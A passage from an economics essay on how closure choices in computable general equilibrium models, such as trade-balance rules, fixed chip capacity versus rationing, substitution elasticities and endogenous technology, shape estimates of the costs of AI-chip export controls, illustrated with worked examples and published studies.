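The fourth rule comes from a puzzle that Martin Feldstein and Charles Horioka described in 1980. Countries with high saving rates also had high investment rates, although one would expect saving to flow abroad if it could earn more there. Fouré, Bénassy-Quéré and Fontagné turned this pattern into a forecasting equation in 2013. They estimated that when a country's saving rate falls by one percentage point of GDP, its investment rate falls in the same year by about 0.65 points if it belongs to the OECD,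 a group of mostly rich countries, and by about 0.16 points if it does not. The trade balance falls by the difference, about 0.35 or 0.84 points.

The evidence doesn't clearly favour one rule for a chip embargo. Yuan and Burfisher cite research showing that capital has often flowed from fast-growing emerging economies to rich countries such as the United States, the reverse of what the rate-of-return rule predicts. They also note that China has restricted capital outflows for years. That seems to favour fixing China's trade balance, but the estimate of 0.16 for countries outside the OECD suggests that trade balances there move a lot. China's trade balance can move even when private outflows are restricted, because the state itself lends abroad when it buys foreign reserves. A study of chip controls should therefore run its model under at least two rules for China.

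### The region left over

A model of one country can let that country borrow freely from a "rest of the world" outside the model. Lemelin points out that a world model has nothing outside it, so all trade balances must add up to zero. If the modeller sets the balances of all regions but one, the last must be whatever brings the total to zero. A separate rule for the last region would give the model one equation too many.

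This *residual region* can distort results. Suppose there are three regions:

| | Income | Balance as a share of income | Balance before the ban | Balance after the ban, with fixed shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | +5% | +50 | +49 |
| B | 2,000 | −1% | −20 | −20 |
| C | 3,000 | −1% | −30 | −30 |
| Sum | | | 0 | −1 |

A chip ban lowers A's income by 2% and leaves the other incomes unchanged. The balances no longer add up to zero, so one region must deviate from its share. If C is the residual region, its deficit shrinks to 29, and its residents must spend 1 less than their share would allow. If C were the United States, a reader could easily mistake this drop in spending for a cost of the American ban, when it comes from the modeller's choice of residual region.

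Modellers can avoid the problem by fixing each region's balance as a share of *world* income. These shares add up to zero before the shock, so they still do afterwards, and it no longer matters which region is the residual. If balances were fixed as sums of money instead, the results would depend on the level chosen for the numeraire, because a surplus of 50 buys less if all prices double.

### Ten billion dollars of lost chip exports

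A small example shows what the trade-balance rule changes. Before a ban on some of its chip exports, a hypothetical economy about the size of Taiwan's produces $800 billion of goods and services. It consumes $500 billion, invests $200 billion, exports $400 billion and imports $300 billion. The ban stops $10 billion of its chip exports. Everyone who loses a job in the chip industry finds another one, so total output stays the same.

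Foreign prices are fixed at 1, and $p$ is the price of the country's own goods relative to foreign ones, which is its *real exchange rate*. Foreigners' demand for the other exports has an elasticity of 4, and residents spend 3/7 of their budget on imports. With $A$ for residents' total spending in billions of dollars, the market for the country's own goods clears after the ban when

$$390\,p^{-4} + \frac{4}{7}\cdot\frac{A}{p} = 800$$

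The closure determines $A$. With a fixed surplus, residents can spend their income minus the surplus, which is $800p - 100$. If the balance is free, the modeller needs another assumption about spending. In the middle column of the table, residents save less so that they can keep buying what they bought before. In the last column, they save a fixed share of their income and investment falls by 2.5%, as in the rate-of-return example with $\varphi = 10$.

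| Change after the ban | Trade balance fixed | Balance free, residents save less | Balance free, investment falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of home goods relative to foreign goods | −0.65% | −0.57% | −0.78% |
| Other exports | +$7.8bn | +$6.7bn | +$9.3bn |
| Imports | −$2.2bn | −$1.0bn | −$4.2bn |
| Trade balance | 0 | −$2.3bn | +$3.5bn |
| Consumption, at old prices | −$1.4bn | 0 | −$1.7bn |
| Investment, at old prices | −$1.2bn | 0 | −$5.0bn |

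When the trade balance is free to adjust, losing $10 billion in chip exports reduces it by only $2.3 billion, even if residents keep up all their spending. The workers and machines that used to make the banned chips now make other things, most of which the country exports. If investors withdraw, the surplus rises, because residents buy fewer foreign machines and the country exports goods that it would otherwise have invested at home.

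The full-employment assumption matters more here than the trade-balance rule. If chip workers stay idle in the first year and residents keep spending as before, output and the trade surplus each fall by $10 billion, and the real exchange rate does not change. The results also depend on how readily foreigners buy more of the other exports. With a fixed balance, the country's goods become 1.4% cheaper if the elasticity of that demand is 2, compared with 0.65% if it is 4.

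In the middle column, the country lends $2.3 billion less to foreigners each year. After ten years it owns $23 billion less in foreign assets, before interest, so its residents will eventually have to consume less. A study that reports only first-year consumption would not show this later loss.

The rule also changes which third countries the ban affects. With a fixed balance, South Korean and Japanese manufacturers face $7.8 billion of additional competition in other goods. If investment falls, they face $9.3 billion, and companies that sell machinery to the chip exporter also lose orders. Other countries, some of which may not trade chips at all, borrow and invest the capital that leaves, so their trade balances worsen by a total of $3.5 billion.

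The importing country has to adjust too. If China can't spend $10 billion on foreign chips and its trade balance is fixed, it must import more of something else, which helps its other suppliers, or export less, which helps its competitors. If the trade balance can change, China can lend the money abroad instead.

### Vietnam's exports under two rules

In a full-size model, the choice of rule can reverse the sign of a result. Yuan and Burfisher raised productivity by 20% in every Vietnamese industry in a dynamic GTAP model with 23 regions. One simulation let capital follow returns in every region, while the other fixed only Vietnam's trade balance, as a share of world income.

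| Vietnam in the year of the shock | Capital follows returns | Trade balance fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Exports | −41.4% | +14.5% |
| Export prices | +9.2% | −2.0% |
| Terms of trade | +9.4% | −1.9% |
| Manufacturing output | falls | rises |

If capital can move toward higher returns, foreign money flows into Vietnam when its productivity rises. Residents spend more on services, which have to come mostly from local workers. Wages rise, workers leave manufacturing, and imports replace the goods the factories no longer make. If the trade balance is fixed instead, Vietnam has to pay for additional imports with additional exports, so it has to cut its export prices to find buyers.

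Vietnam's capital stock is the same in both simulations that year because new investment only becomes usable capital a year later. The first-year differences therefore come entirely from who lends and who spends. Capital contributes to the later differences. By 2021, Vietnam has 1.02 units of capital per unit of labour if capital follows returns, compared with 0.90 in the baseline. With a fixed balance, the ratio ends slightly below the baseline.

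Both simulations start from a baseline in which capital flows respond to rates of return, so the fixed-balance simulation uses a different rule from its baseline. Yuan and Burfisher acknowledge that the two should normally match, but they tested matching baselines and found only small differences.

A chip ban would affect a whole economy less than a 20% rise in productivity, but the mechanism also works in reverse, as the last column of the chip exporter's table shows. If a ban makes investment in Taiwan less profitable, the rate-of-return rule sends capital abroad and makes Taiwan's other exports grow more than they would with a fixed trade balance. A rise in Taiwanese machinery exports in such a study may therefore come from the closure, and is not enough on its own to conclude that machinery makers gain from chip controls.

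### The same tariffs with much larger losses

In *Containing China versus Choking the Asian Economy*, Cheong, Lim and Ryu (2023) compare two closures for simulating a US–China split. They divide the world into seven regions and ten industries and simulate tariffs of 25%, 50% and 100%, each under a standard GTAP closure and under what they call an "inefficiency" closure, which fixes saving.

| Change in GDP, % | Standard, 25% tariff | Inefficiency, 25% tariff | Standard, 100% tariff | Inefficiency, 100% tariff |
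|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and Hong Kong | −4.18 | −9.71 | −9.01 | −18.84 |
| South Korea | −0.75 | −3.01 | −1.52 | −7.10 |
| Other Asian countries | −0.62 | −3.34 | −1.47 | −8.34 |
| Japan | −0.33 | −1.80 | −0.73 | −5.65 |
| Europe | −0.18 | −0.64 | −0.40 | −3.44 |
| United States | −0.14 | −0.38 | −0.37 | −1.47 |
| Rest of the world | −0.24 | −1.71 | −0.57 | −5.02 |

The second closure roughly doubles China's loss but multiplies the rest of the world's by seven at the lower tariff and by almost nine at the higher one. At a 100% tariff, China's loss as a share of GDP is six times South Korea's under the standard closure and less than three times South Korea's under the second. The loss for the group of other Asian countries, which includes Taiwan, India and ASEAN, also overtakes South Korea's. Cheong and colleagues attribute this to the group's greater dependence on foreign investment.

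These figures estimate the effects of tariffs, not chip controls. The tariffs apply to goods in general and raise revenue, whereas a chip ban covers a few products and raises none. The paper doesn't specify which countries charge the tariffs. China's 4.18% loss seems too large for a 25% tariff between the United States and China alone, so the tariffs probably involve other countries too.

The names of the closures are also confusing. Cheong and colleagues say they compare a Keynesian closure, which fixes the real exchange rate and lets capital flow in, with a neoclassical one, in which saving determines investment. But their results tables use neither name. The researchers describe the standard version as one where capital moves to wherever returns are highest, and say they override this by fixing saving because a US–China split would restrict capital flows.

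The saving rule alone can hardly explain why China's GDP falls by an additional 5.5 percentage points at the 25% tariff in the study by Cheong and colleagues, so something else must have changed. In a static model, investment does not add to the capital stock within the simulation. If labour, capital and technology are also fixed, the saving rule can change what a country produces and who buys it, but has little effect on total output. In the chip exporter's table, for example, output is $800 billion in every column.

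The additional loss probably comes from a smaller capital stock. If employment and technology did not change and capital earns 40% to 50% of income, China's capital stock would have to be 11% to 14% smaller to explain the additional loss at the 25% tariff, and 20% to 25% smaller at the 100% tariff. Cheong and colleagues write that they use "the capital stock (fixed savings) of each region as a closure", and they describe their results as long-run differences between steady states. They also cite, though on another point, the paper that showed GTAP users how to combine a fixed saving rate with an adjustable capital stock.

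### How saving changes the capital stock

That paper is Francois, McDonald and Nordström (1996), in *Liberalization and Capital Accumulation in the GTAP Model*. In its simplest version, an economy produces

$$Y = A\,K^{a}L^{1-a}$$

where $A$ now stands for productivity and $a$ is capital's share of income. Households save a fixed share $s$, and a share $d$ of the capital stock wears out each year. The capital stock stops changing when saving just replaces what wears out, or $sY = dK$. Substituting this into the production function gives

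$$K = \left(\frac{sA}{d}\right)^{1/(1-a)}L$$

If a trade restriction lowers productivity by 1%, output falls by 1% at once. Households then save less, capital shrinks, and output falls further, until the total loss reaches about $1/(1-a)$ percent, where $a$ is capital's share of income. The total loss is 1.33% if $a = 0.25$ and 1.67% if $a = 0.4$. The modeller captures this capital effect in GTAP with a closure swap that makes the capital stock endogenous and fixes the ratio of investment to capital.

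The one-good chip economy, where $a = 0.4$, fits this rule well when residents keep the scarcity rent. Halving chip imports costs it 0.95% of GDP with fixed capital and employment, and 1.6% once capital has adjusted to a fixed saving rate. If foreigners collect the rent, the loss after adjustment is 3.3%, because residents lose more income and save correspondingly less. How much the same closure magnifies losses can therefore depend heavily on who collects the rent.

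The simple multiplier is still far too small to explain the results of Cheong and colleagues. Capital would have to earn 57% of income for the multiplier to raise China's loss from 4.18% to 9.71%, and an unrealistic 89% to raise the rest of the world's loss from 0.57% to 5.02%.

The complete version of the closure allows for larger effects because it includes the price of capital goods. Francois and colleagues derive

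$$\frac{K_1}{K_0} = \frac{Y_1}{Y_0}\cdot\frac{P_0}{P_1}$$

where $P$ is the price of capital goods relative to consumer goods, and 0 and 1 mark the situations before and after the policy. If machines become more expensive, the same saving buys fewer of them. In the rest of the world, a rise of roughly 5% in this price would be enough to reconcile the two GDP figures for the 100% tariff. China is a major supplier of machinery and electrical equipment, so high tariffs on its goods could plausibly raise the price that much.

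Cheong and colleagues report neither capital stocks nor capital-goods prices, so this explanation is an inference. If it is right, the 4.18% estimate applies before China's capital stock has had time to shrink, and the 9.71% estimate applies after it has shrunk. The gap between them then measures the effect of letting capital adjust and is weak evidence of how much the trade-balance rule matters.

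Even among long-run closures, the saving rule can change the sign of a result. Francois and colleagues simulated the Uruguay Round, the global trade agreement of the 1990s, with three treatments of capital. They held net capital flows between regions fixed in all three, so the trade-balance rule does not explain the differences in results.

| Change in real GDP, % | Capital fixed | Saving rate fixed, capital adjusts | Return on capital fixed, capital adjusts |
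|---|---|---|---|
| China | +1.6 | +4.9 | +0.3 |
| Japan | +0.1 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| Latin America | +0.1 | +1.0 | +3.6 |
| South Asia | +1.2 | +1.4 | −0.4 |
| European Union | +0.3 | +0.2 | +1.4 |

The agreement raised China's income but lowered the return on its capital, by 2.6% before the capital stock adjusted. Households that save a fixed share of their income save more when their income rises, whatever the return, so China's capital stock grew by 8.7% and the return ended up 9.3% lower. In the last column, households saved less until the return recovered to its old level, and China's capital stock shrank by 3.4%.

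Francois and colleagues doubted that trade policy changes saving rates much, which favours the middle column. For chips, the choice between a fixed saving rate and a fixed return would matter most in a country where an embargo lowers income but makes investment more profitable, as it might if domestic chip makers expanded quickly under the ban. The capital stock would then shrink with a fixed saving rate but grow with a fixed return. In the one-good chip economy, which has no domestic chip makers, capital falls under both rules, but more with a fixed return.

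## Chip supply: fixed capacity, flexible prices or rationing

In the Taiwan-sized example, the workers and machines that had made the banned chips switched to other exports. A real chip plant can make little else, and in 2026 it doesn't need to, because other customers want the chips. In standard CGE models every market clears, so no customers are left waiting. If factories are full and buyers are queueing, a ban can cost the exporting country far less than such a model predicts, or even nothing.

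### Whether the factories are still full

AI chips were still scarce in the autumn of 2026. On 15 October, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said the gap between supply and demand remained large (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). He could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers were raising their orders while TSMC expanded. One bottleneck is CoWoS, the packaging technique that joins a processor to its memory. TSMC's capacity for it was "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). By September, CoWoS and TSMC's two most advanced production processes were all in short supply, and the company was shifting capacity between customers (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). There is less evidence on memory, though an S&P Global analysis cited by ABC News lists it as a bottleneck.

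New packaging capacity takes time to add because the equipment arrives seven to nine months after the order at the earliest. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, expected the resulting expansion in 2027. Chip plants take longer. TSMC has nearly 25 building projects under way, but its second Arizona plant will start volume production only in the third quarter of 2027 and an additional plant in Tainan in the first half of 2028, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*. A model can therefore hold capacity fixed for the first year, but not for the next ten years.

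Prices are rising too. Chen (2026) reported in *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* that packaging companies and makers of older kinds of chips had raised their prices, and TSMC was considering a 20% increase for CoWoS, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. But the gap Wei described means that prices have not risen far enough to clear the market. The market seems to combine rising prices with a queue.

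### One hundred chips

Suppose chipmakers sell 100 chips, 20 of them to China, at a price of 1. Demand elsewhere has an elasticity of −1, so other buyers purchase $80/P$ chips at price $P$. The exporting countries then ban sales to China.

| | Price | Chips made | Chips for other buyers | Sellers' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 1.00 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| After: output fixed | 0.80 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
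| After: supply perfectly elastic | 1.00 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| After: queue at a posted price | 1.00 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If output is fixed, the price has to fall to 0.8 before other buyers take all 100 chips, 25% more than before. If supply is perfectly elastic, output falls to 80 and they gain nothing. In the last row, other buyers already wanted at least 100 chips at the posted price but could get only 80. They now get the chips that China cannot have, so they again receive 25% more, and sellers lose no revenue.

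Revenue falls by 20 in both the second and third rows, but the effect on chipmakers' profits differs. With fixed output, they still pay to make 100 chips, so their profits fall by the full 20. With perfectly elastic supply and full competition, price equals cost, so they save as much as they lose in revenue. AI chips, however, sell for more than they cost to make. 郑 reported that TSMC alone kept 58.7% of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. If a chip costs 0.4 to make and its price stays at 1, sellers lose 12 in profit when they sell 20 fewer chips.

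With fixed output, most of the chipmakers' loss is somebody else's gain. The lower price is worth

$$\int_{0.8}^{1}\frac{80}{P}\,dP = 80\ln 1.25 = 17.9$$

to the other buyers. Suppose all the sellers and three-quarters of these buyers are American. The sellers lose 20, American buyers gain 13.4 and buyers in third countries gain 4.5, so the United States loses 6.6. An estimate based on the sellers' revenue would put the American loss three times too high, and would miss that third countries benefit.

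The queue can turn the cost into a gain. If other buyers wanted exactly 100 chips at the posted price, and the chips go to whoever values them most, the extra 20 are worth 22.3 to customers who pay 20 for them, so the exporting side gains 2.3 overall and China bears the entire loss. This holds only if the queue is at least as long as China's order. If the others wanted 90 chips at the posted price, sellers would have to cut the price to 0.9 to sell all 100, losing 10 in revenue.

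China gets 20 fewer chips in every case, but the ban is easier to evade when the price outside China falls than when buyers there have to queue. At a price of 0.8, smugglers pay less for chips and foreign data centres can offer Chinese customers cheaper computing time. When there is a queue, a smuggler first has to get a chip that another buyer is waiting for.

The supply elasticity also depends on how long chipmakers have to adjust. With an elasticity of 1, the price falls to 0.89, chipmakers produce 89 chips and other buyers get 12% more. Other buyers' initial 25% gain would therefore shrink over the years, as chipmakers that have lost the Chinese market build fewer plants than they otherwise would.

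Standard closures cover the first two cases. ORANI's short-run closure keeps chip output nearly constant, and the usual GTAP closure, with its mobile capital, makes supply more elastic. Neither includes rationing, but a modeller could add it by fixing both the chip price and output and letting a virtual tax on buyers adjust until demand equals supply. The model would then have to return the tax revenue to the buyers, because customers who get a chip at the posted price keep the scarcity rent.

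Nvidia's results look most like fixed capacity with a queue. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion, or 2% of the total. *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the company forecast $130 billion for the next quarter without any data-centre sales to China. The forecast doesn't prove that losing the Chinese sales didn't reduce total revenue, because Nvidia might have sold even more with them. Freed capacity is also not always useful. TSMC makes the H200 with an older process, so cancelling one frees packaging capacity but no space on the newest production lines. The roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong fit none of the three cases, because they are finished but unused.

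### Rationing and market-clearing prices in 3,160 trade cuts

Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, compared fixed and flexible prices on a much larger scale. They used the OECD's 2022 table of trade between 80 economies with 50 industries each. For each of the 3,160 pairs, they calculated what each economy would lose if nearly all trade between the two were cut.

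In the model's main version, prices are fixed and companies ration goods. A tenth of the banned trade continues. Companies try to replace the rest through their existing suppliers and customers, but fail to replace 30% of it. A factory that runs short of one input produces less and delivers less to all its customers, who then produce less. The calculation repeats until deliveries stop changing.

Their Online Appendix models the same cuts with prices that adjust to clear every market. Buyers switch between countries' versions of a product with an elasticity that varies by industry and is 4.2 for electronics. Each industry's labour and capital are fixed, so it can expand only by using more materials. The solver found a solution for 3,154 pairs. Losses in the table are percentages of gross output, which includes materials that companies sell to one another.

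| Trade cut between A and B | A's loss, fixed prices | A's loss, flexible prices | B's loss, fixed prices | B's loss, flexible prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 0.56 | 0.34 | 1.37 | 0.66 |
| China and Taiwan | 0.63 | 0.26 | 7.43 | 3.27 |
| China and South Korea | 0.86 | 0.40 | 5.55 | 3.03 |
| China and Japan | 0.89 | 0.49 | 2.57 | 1.50 |
| Russia and Kazakhstan | 0.54 | 0.20 | 3.46 | 3.92 |

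The size of the losses depends heavily on the closure. For the 13 pairs that Bhattathiripad and Veetil discuss by name, flexible prices reduce the world's loss to a median of 43% of its fixed-price value. An individual country can still lose more when prices adjust, as Kazakhstan does. Across all pairs, flexible prices lower the median loss by 11% for the harder-hit country and by 28% for its partner, and the losses become more unequal in two-thirds of cases.

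Which country loses more changes much less between the two versions. Where one country's loss under fixed prices was at least one and a half times the other's, the same country was harder hit in both versions 95% of the time. The United States and China remained the countries best able to hurt their partners while losing little themselves. Most of this comes from size, since the same lost trade is a smaller share of a larger economy, whatever happens to prices.

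Third countries cannot gain under fixed prices, because that closure prevents any industry from producing more than it did before the cut. When prices are flexible, 46 of the 78 third countries, including Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan, gain from a break between the United States and China, but no third country's output rises by as much as half a percent in any of the cuts.

This rationing differs from the queue in the chip example. Bhattathiripad and Veetil start from an economy in which every buyer already has what it ordered, so a seller that loses a customer has no waiting buyer to sell to, and fixed prices make its loss larger. In the chip example, the seller avoids the loss by selling to the next buyer in the queue. A study with fixed prices can therefore overstate or understate the cost of a chip ban, depending on whether it includes the buyers who were already waiting.

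#### Where the difference comes from

A company that loses a customer can often find another by cutting its price. It earns less but keeps producing. A company that loses a supplier has no such remedy, because the remaining suppliers' products are imperfect substitutes and its inputs become dearer. In the flexible-price version, each producer's output depends on how far its input prices rise relative to its own selling price. For small changes,

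$$\text{output loss} \approx \frac{1}{2}\times\frac{\text{spending on materials}}{\text{spending on labour and capital}}\times\text{relative rise in input prices}$$

A break between the United States and China raises input prices relative to selling prices by 0.81% for American producers and 0.56% for Chinese ones. China still loses more because its producers spend 2.1 times as much on materials as on labour and capital, compared with 0.9 times for American producers. The formula gives losses of 0.36% for the United States and 0.59% for China, close to the simulated 0.34% and 0.66%.

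Flexible prices reduce Taiwan's output loss from 7.4% to 3.3%, but they help Taiwanese incomes less, because gross output, like real GDP, does not count the income that sellers lose when prices fall.

The fixed-price and flexible-price cases also differ in more than prices, as Bhattathiripad and Veetil acknowledge. The fixed-price case assumes that 30% of displaced trade finds no new partner, and its losses grow almost in proportion to that share. For the country pairs they tested, a share between 13% and 26% would have produced the same loss for the harder-hit country as flexible prices did. Evidence from past trade disruptions suggests a share of 5% to 10% for standard commodities and 50% to 80% for specialised inputs. AI chips surely belong with the specialised inputs, so the fixed-price losses from a cut in their supply would be well above those calculated with the 30% assumption.

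The flexible-price version also assumes that households keep spending the same amount of money when their income falls, and that saving and the current account absorb the difference. When spending follows income instead, China's loss from the break with the United States rises from 0.66% to 0.82%, and Taiwan's loss from a break with China rises from 3.3% to 3.8%.

### Why large cuts cost disproportionately more

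A company can make up for losing a tenth of its chips by running the rest for longer hours, but it can't make up for losing half that way. In a model, the elasticity of substitution between chips and other inputs determines how fast the damage grows as more chips are lost. The next table uses the one-good chip economy, with chips at 5% of costs and labour and capital fixed.

| Fall in output, % | 10% fewer chips | 25% fewer chips | 50% fewer chips |
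|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Elasticity 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Elasticity 0.15 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 19.8 |

The elasticity changes the loss almost sixfold for a 50% cut but hardly matters for a small one. In the last row, a cut five times as large causes a loss 28 times as large.

The reason is that losing another 1% of the chips reduces output by roughly 1% multiplied by the chips' share of costs. At an elasticity of 1, this share stays at 5%. At lower elasticities, the price of chips rises faster than their quantity falls, so their share of costs grows. With an elasticity of 0.15, it reaches 9% after a 10% cut, 21% after a 25% cut and 73% after a 50% cut, at which point losing another 1% of the chips reduces output by about 0.7%.

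Wang Bin, He Jinling and Wang Hang applied this idea to China's information and communications industry in *中美科技竞争与信息通信产业链安全研究*, using an elasticity of 0.15 from earlier research. To a first approximation, a 1% fall in the industry's productivity lowers China's total output by 0.21%. Low substitutability makes negative shocks 14.37% more harmful and positive ones 14.37% less beneficial, so a subsidy would not fully offset a sanction of the same size. On comparable OECD data, the amplification is 11.9% for China, 6.6% for South Korea and 3.2% for the United States.

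Each of these percentages applies only to a particular shock size, because amplification grows in proportion to the shock in the approximation that Wang Bin and colleagues use. Their charts suggest that the 14.37% figure is for the largest shock they plotted, a productivity fall of about 39%. For a 1% fall, amplification would then be only about 0.3%. The approximation also fails when substitution is hardest. For the 50% chip cut with an elasticity of 0.15, it gives a loss of 9.5%, less than half the correct 19.8%.

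### The German gas debate

Economists had a similar argument in 2022 about what would happen if Germany lost its Russian gas, and events partly settled it. That March, Rüdiger Bachmann and eight colleagues published *What if?*, which predicted that an immediate stop of Russian energy imports would cost Germany between 0.5% and 3% of GDP. It assumed a gas shortfall of about 30%. A multi-country model with flexible prices and trade gave a loss of 0.2% to 0.3%. They reached the higher figures by assuming much lower elasticities and adding a safety margin.

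Critics thought even 3% was far too low. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on such calculations. Industry leaders warned that a chemical plant without gas would stop production, and that its customers would soon have to stop too. The economist Tom Krebs estimated production losses of roughly 3% to 8% of GDP, before counting any fall in demand. In terms of the chip example, the critics expected rationing with almost no substitution.

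Russia reduced deliveries through the Nord Stream pipeline from June 2022 and ended them around the start of September. German gas consumption fell by about a fifth. Energy-intensive industries cut production sharply, but the cuts did not spread through the rest of industry. German GDP still grew by 1–2% in 2022 and shrank by less than 1% in 2023.

That refutes the most pessimistic forecasts for the cut-off that took place, but it does not show where in the range of 0.5% to 3% the loss lay. Measuring the loss would require a comparison with a Germany that kept its gas, which nobody observed. In January 2022 the German government had expected growth of 3.6% for the year, about two percentage points more than the country achieved, but higher interest rates and the other effects of the war account for part of the shortfall. The cut-off was also less severe than the embargo that Bachmann and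 colleagues had studied, because Germany had an extra five months to fill its storage and find new suppliers, and the winter was mild.

Bhattathiripad and Veetil estimate that a complete break with Russia would reduce Germany's gross output by 0.57% with fixed prices and 0.38% with flexible prices. Both figures probably understate how hard it is to replace gas, because their data combine crude oil and natural gas into a single industry. A German factory in the model can therefore replace Russian gas with Norwegian oil. GTAP models have a similar problem, because they group AI chips with phones and so treat a phone as a possible replacement for a chip in a Chinese data centre.

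German companies found substitutes that engineers looking at a single plant would have missed. Some chemical companies, for example, imported ammonia instead of making it from gas. A whole economy can therefore have a higher elasticity than any of its factories. Chinese companies can do something similar by renting computing power abroad, as far as the November 2026 rule still allows it. But Norwegian or American gas works just as well as Russian gas, whereas China has no equally good replacement for the best AI chips. The low elasticities that were too pessimistic for German gas could therefore still be realistic for the first year of a complete chip embargo.

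## Technology held fixed or allowed to respond

German companies coped with the loss of Russian gas mostly by using technology they already had. The chip controls are meant to keep Chinese companies from catching up in chips and AI over a longer period. Most CGE studies rule this effect out because the modeller sets productivity outside the model. When Cui and colleagues simulated subsidies to China's electronics industry, for example, the industry grew, but nothing in a standard GTAP model lets a larger industry become better at making chips.

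Holding technology fixed is a closure choice, like holding employment fixed. In the one-good chip economy with fixed technology, the same inputs yield the same output before and after the embargo. Letting productivity change adds an unknown, so the model needs another equation, and economists disagree about which one.

### Three equations for productivity

Companies may learn from what they buy. Góes and Bekkers (2023), in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, assume that a manager who uses a well-designed foreign component gets ideas from it a year later. For an industry that buys a single kind of input, their equation becomes

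$$\Delta\lambda_d = a\sum_s \pi_{sd}^{\,1-\beta}\,\lambda_s^{\,\beta}$$

Here $\lambda_s$ is the technology level of country $s$, $\pi_{sd}$ is the share of country $d$'s inputs that it buys from $s$ (which can be $d$ itself), $a$ is the rate at which ideas arrive, and $\beta$ measures how much a new idea depends on the one that inspired it. Góes and Bekkers set $\beta$ at 0.44.

Suppose a country buys 30% of its inputs from a foreign country with four times its technology level. Halving that share reduces the flow of new ideas by 12%, cutting it to 1% reduces the flow by 35%, and ending the imports reduces it by 43%. Even a small quantity of smuggled goods therefore transfers some knowledge. Such a transfer is doubtful for AI chips, since buying an H200 teaches a company little about how to make one.

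Technology may also depend on research that companies pay for out of sales. Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, a working paper from Peking University's business school, combine this idea with the spread of knowledge through trade. Without the spread of knowledge, their long-run equations for one industry reduce to

$$w_iR_i = \frac{S_i}{1+\theta}, \qquad T_i \propto R_i^{\,\xi}$$

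where $S_i$ is the industry's sales after tariffs, $R_i$ the number of researchers, $w_i$ their wage and $T_i$ the technology level. The trade elasticity $\theta$ measures how strongly buyers respond to cost differences. It is 5.38 for computers and electronics, so research takes up 16% of sales. With $\xi = 0.9$, the paper's value, an industry that loses a tenth of its researchers ends up with a 9% lower technology level.

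Neither $\lambda$ nor $T$ measures productivity directly, because costs depend on the technology level raised to the power $-1/\theta$. A 9% lower level therefore raises costs in electronics by only about 2%.

The remaining candidate is learning by doing, in which producers improve with practice:

$$c = c_0\left(\frac{Z}{Z_0}\right)^{-b}$$

The unit cost $c$ falls in proportion to $Z^{-b}$ as the producer's total output to date, $Z$, grows. If each doubling of $Z$ cuts costs by 20%, then $b = 0.32$. An embargo that brings domestic chip makers more customers therefore lowers their costs. Neither Góes and Bekkers nor Ma and colleagues include this effect. It would be modest at the scale Cui and colleagues simulated. If Chinese electronics output were 5.1% higher every year, $Z$ would eventually be 5.1% higher and costs 1.6% lower.

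### Two blocs that stop learning from each other

Góes and Bekkers divided the world into a Western bloc around the United States and an Eastern bloc around China, using countries' votes in the UN General Assembly. Their model has 10 regions and 6 sectors, starts from GTAP data for 2014 and runs to 2040. To simulate a complete split, they raised iceberg trade costs between the blocs by 160 percentage points, which removed 98% of the trade between them.

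When Góes and Bekkers simulated a complete split between the Eastern and Western blocs, real income fell by 8% to 12% in the Eastern regions and by 1% to 8% in the Western ones. When they raised trade costs only for electronics, losses ranged from 0.4% to 1.9%. China's electronics industry then lost about as much technology as in the complete split, but its other industries lost little.

These percentages are averages over the whole period. Since a gap in technology widens with time, the loss in 2040 itself is probably larger.

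Most of the damage in the poorest regions came from the reduced spread of ideas. In India, static losses were 1% to 2% of real income and dynamic losses 7% to 10%, depending on whether the blocs cut off trade or only raised tariffs. Including the spread of ideas hardly changed the result for Russia, which started out richer and bought fewer Western components.

India's large loss depends on $\beta$, which Góes and Bekkers chose to make their model reproduce economic growth between 2004 and 2019. Actual growth across regions averaged 3.6% a year. The model produces 2.2% with $\beta = 0$, 3.6% with 0.44 and 5.0% with 0.5. Poor countries also caught up because of better schools, foreign investment and economic reforms, but in the model almost all the growth that labour and capital don't explain comes from imported inputs. The model therefore probably exaggerates what a country loses when those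 imports stop.

The electronics simulation is also a poor stand-in for chip controls. It blocks trade in both directions, so China loses Western customers for its phones as well as Western chips. The closure adds to the losses. Góes and Bekkers fixed each region's saving rate and, in every region but one, its trade balance as a share of income. Investment therefore falls with income, which shrinks the capital stock.

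### Technology that moves through investment and licences

A company can obtain foreign technology without importing any goods, for example through a licence or a foreign owner. Jinji and Ozawa (2024), in *Impact of Technological Decoupling between the United States and China on Trade and Welfare*, built a model of 89 countries around this channel, using data for 2016. Each country invests in *technology capital*, meaning know-how that many countries can use at once. Output of intermediate goods in country $j$ is

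$$Q_j = A_jK_j^{1-\phi_j}M_j^{\phi_j}, \qquad M_j = \prod_i\left(\omega_{ij}N_i\right)^{\eta_i}$$

Here $N_i$ is the technology capital that country $i$ owns, $\omega_{ij}$ is the extent to which country $j$ can use it, and $\eta_i$ is country $i$'s weight in world technology. The full version ignores technology flows below a minimum size. Jinji and Ozawa simulated a split between the United States and China by cutting $\omega$ between them by 80% and raising the cost of trade in sensitive goods by 20%.

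| Change in welfare, % | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Less technology transfer | −0.13 | −0.33 |
| Higher trade costs | −0.27 | −0.08 |
| Both | −0.41 | −0.41 |

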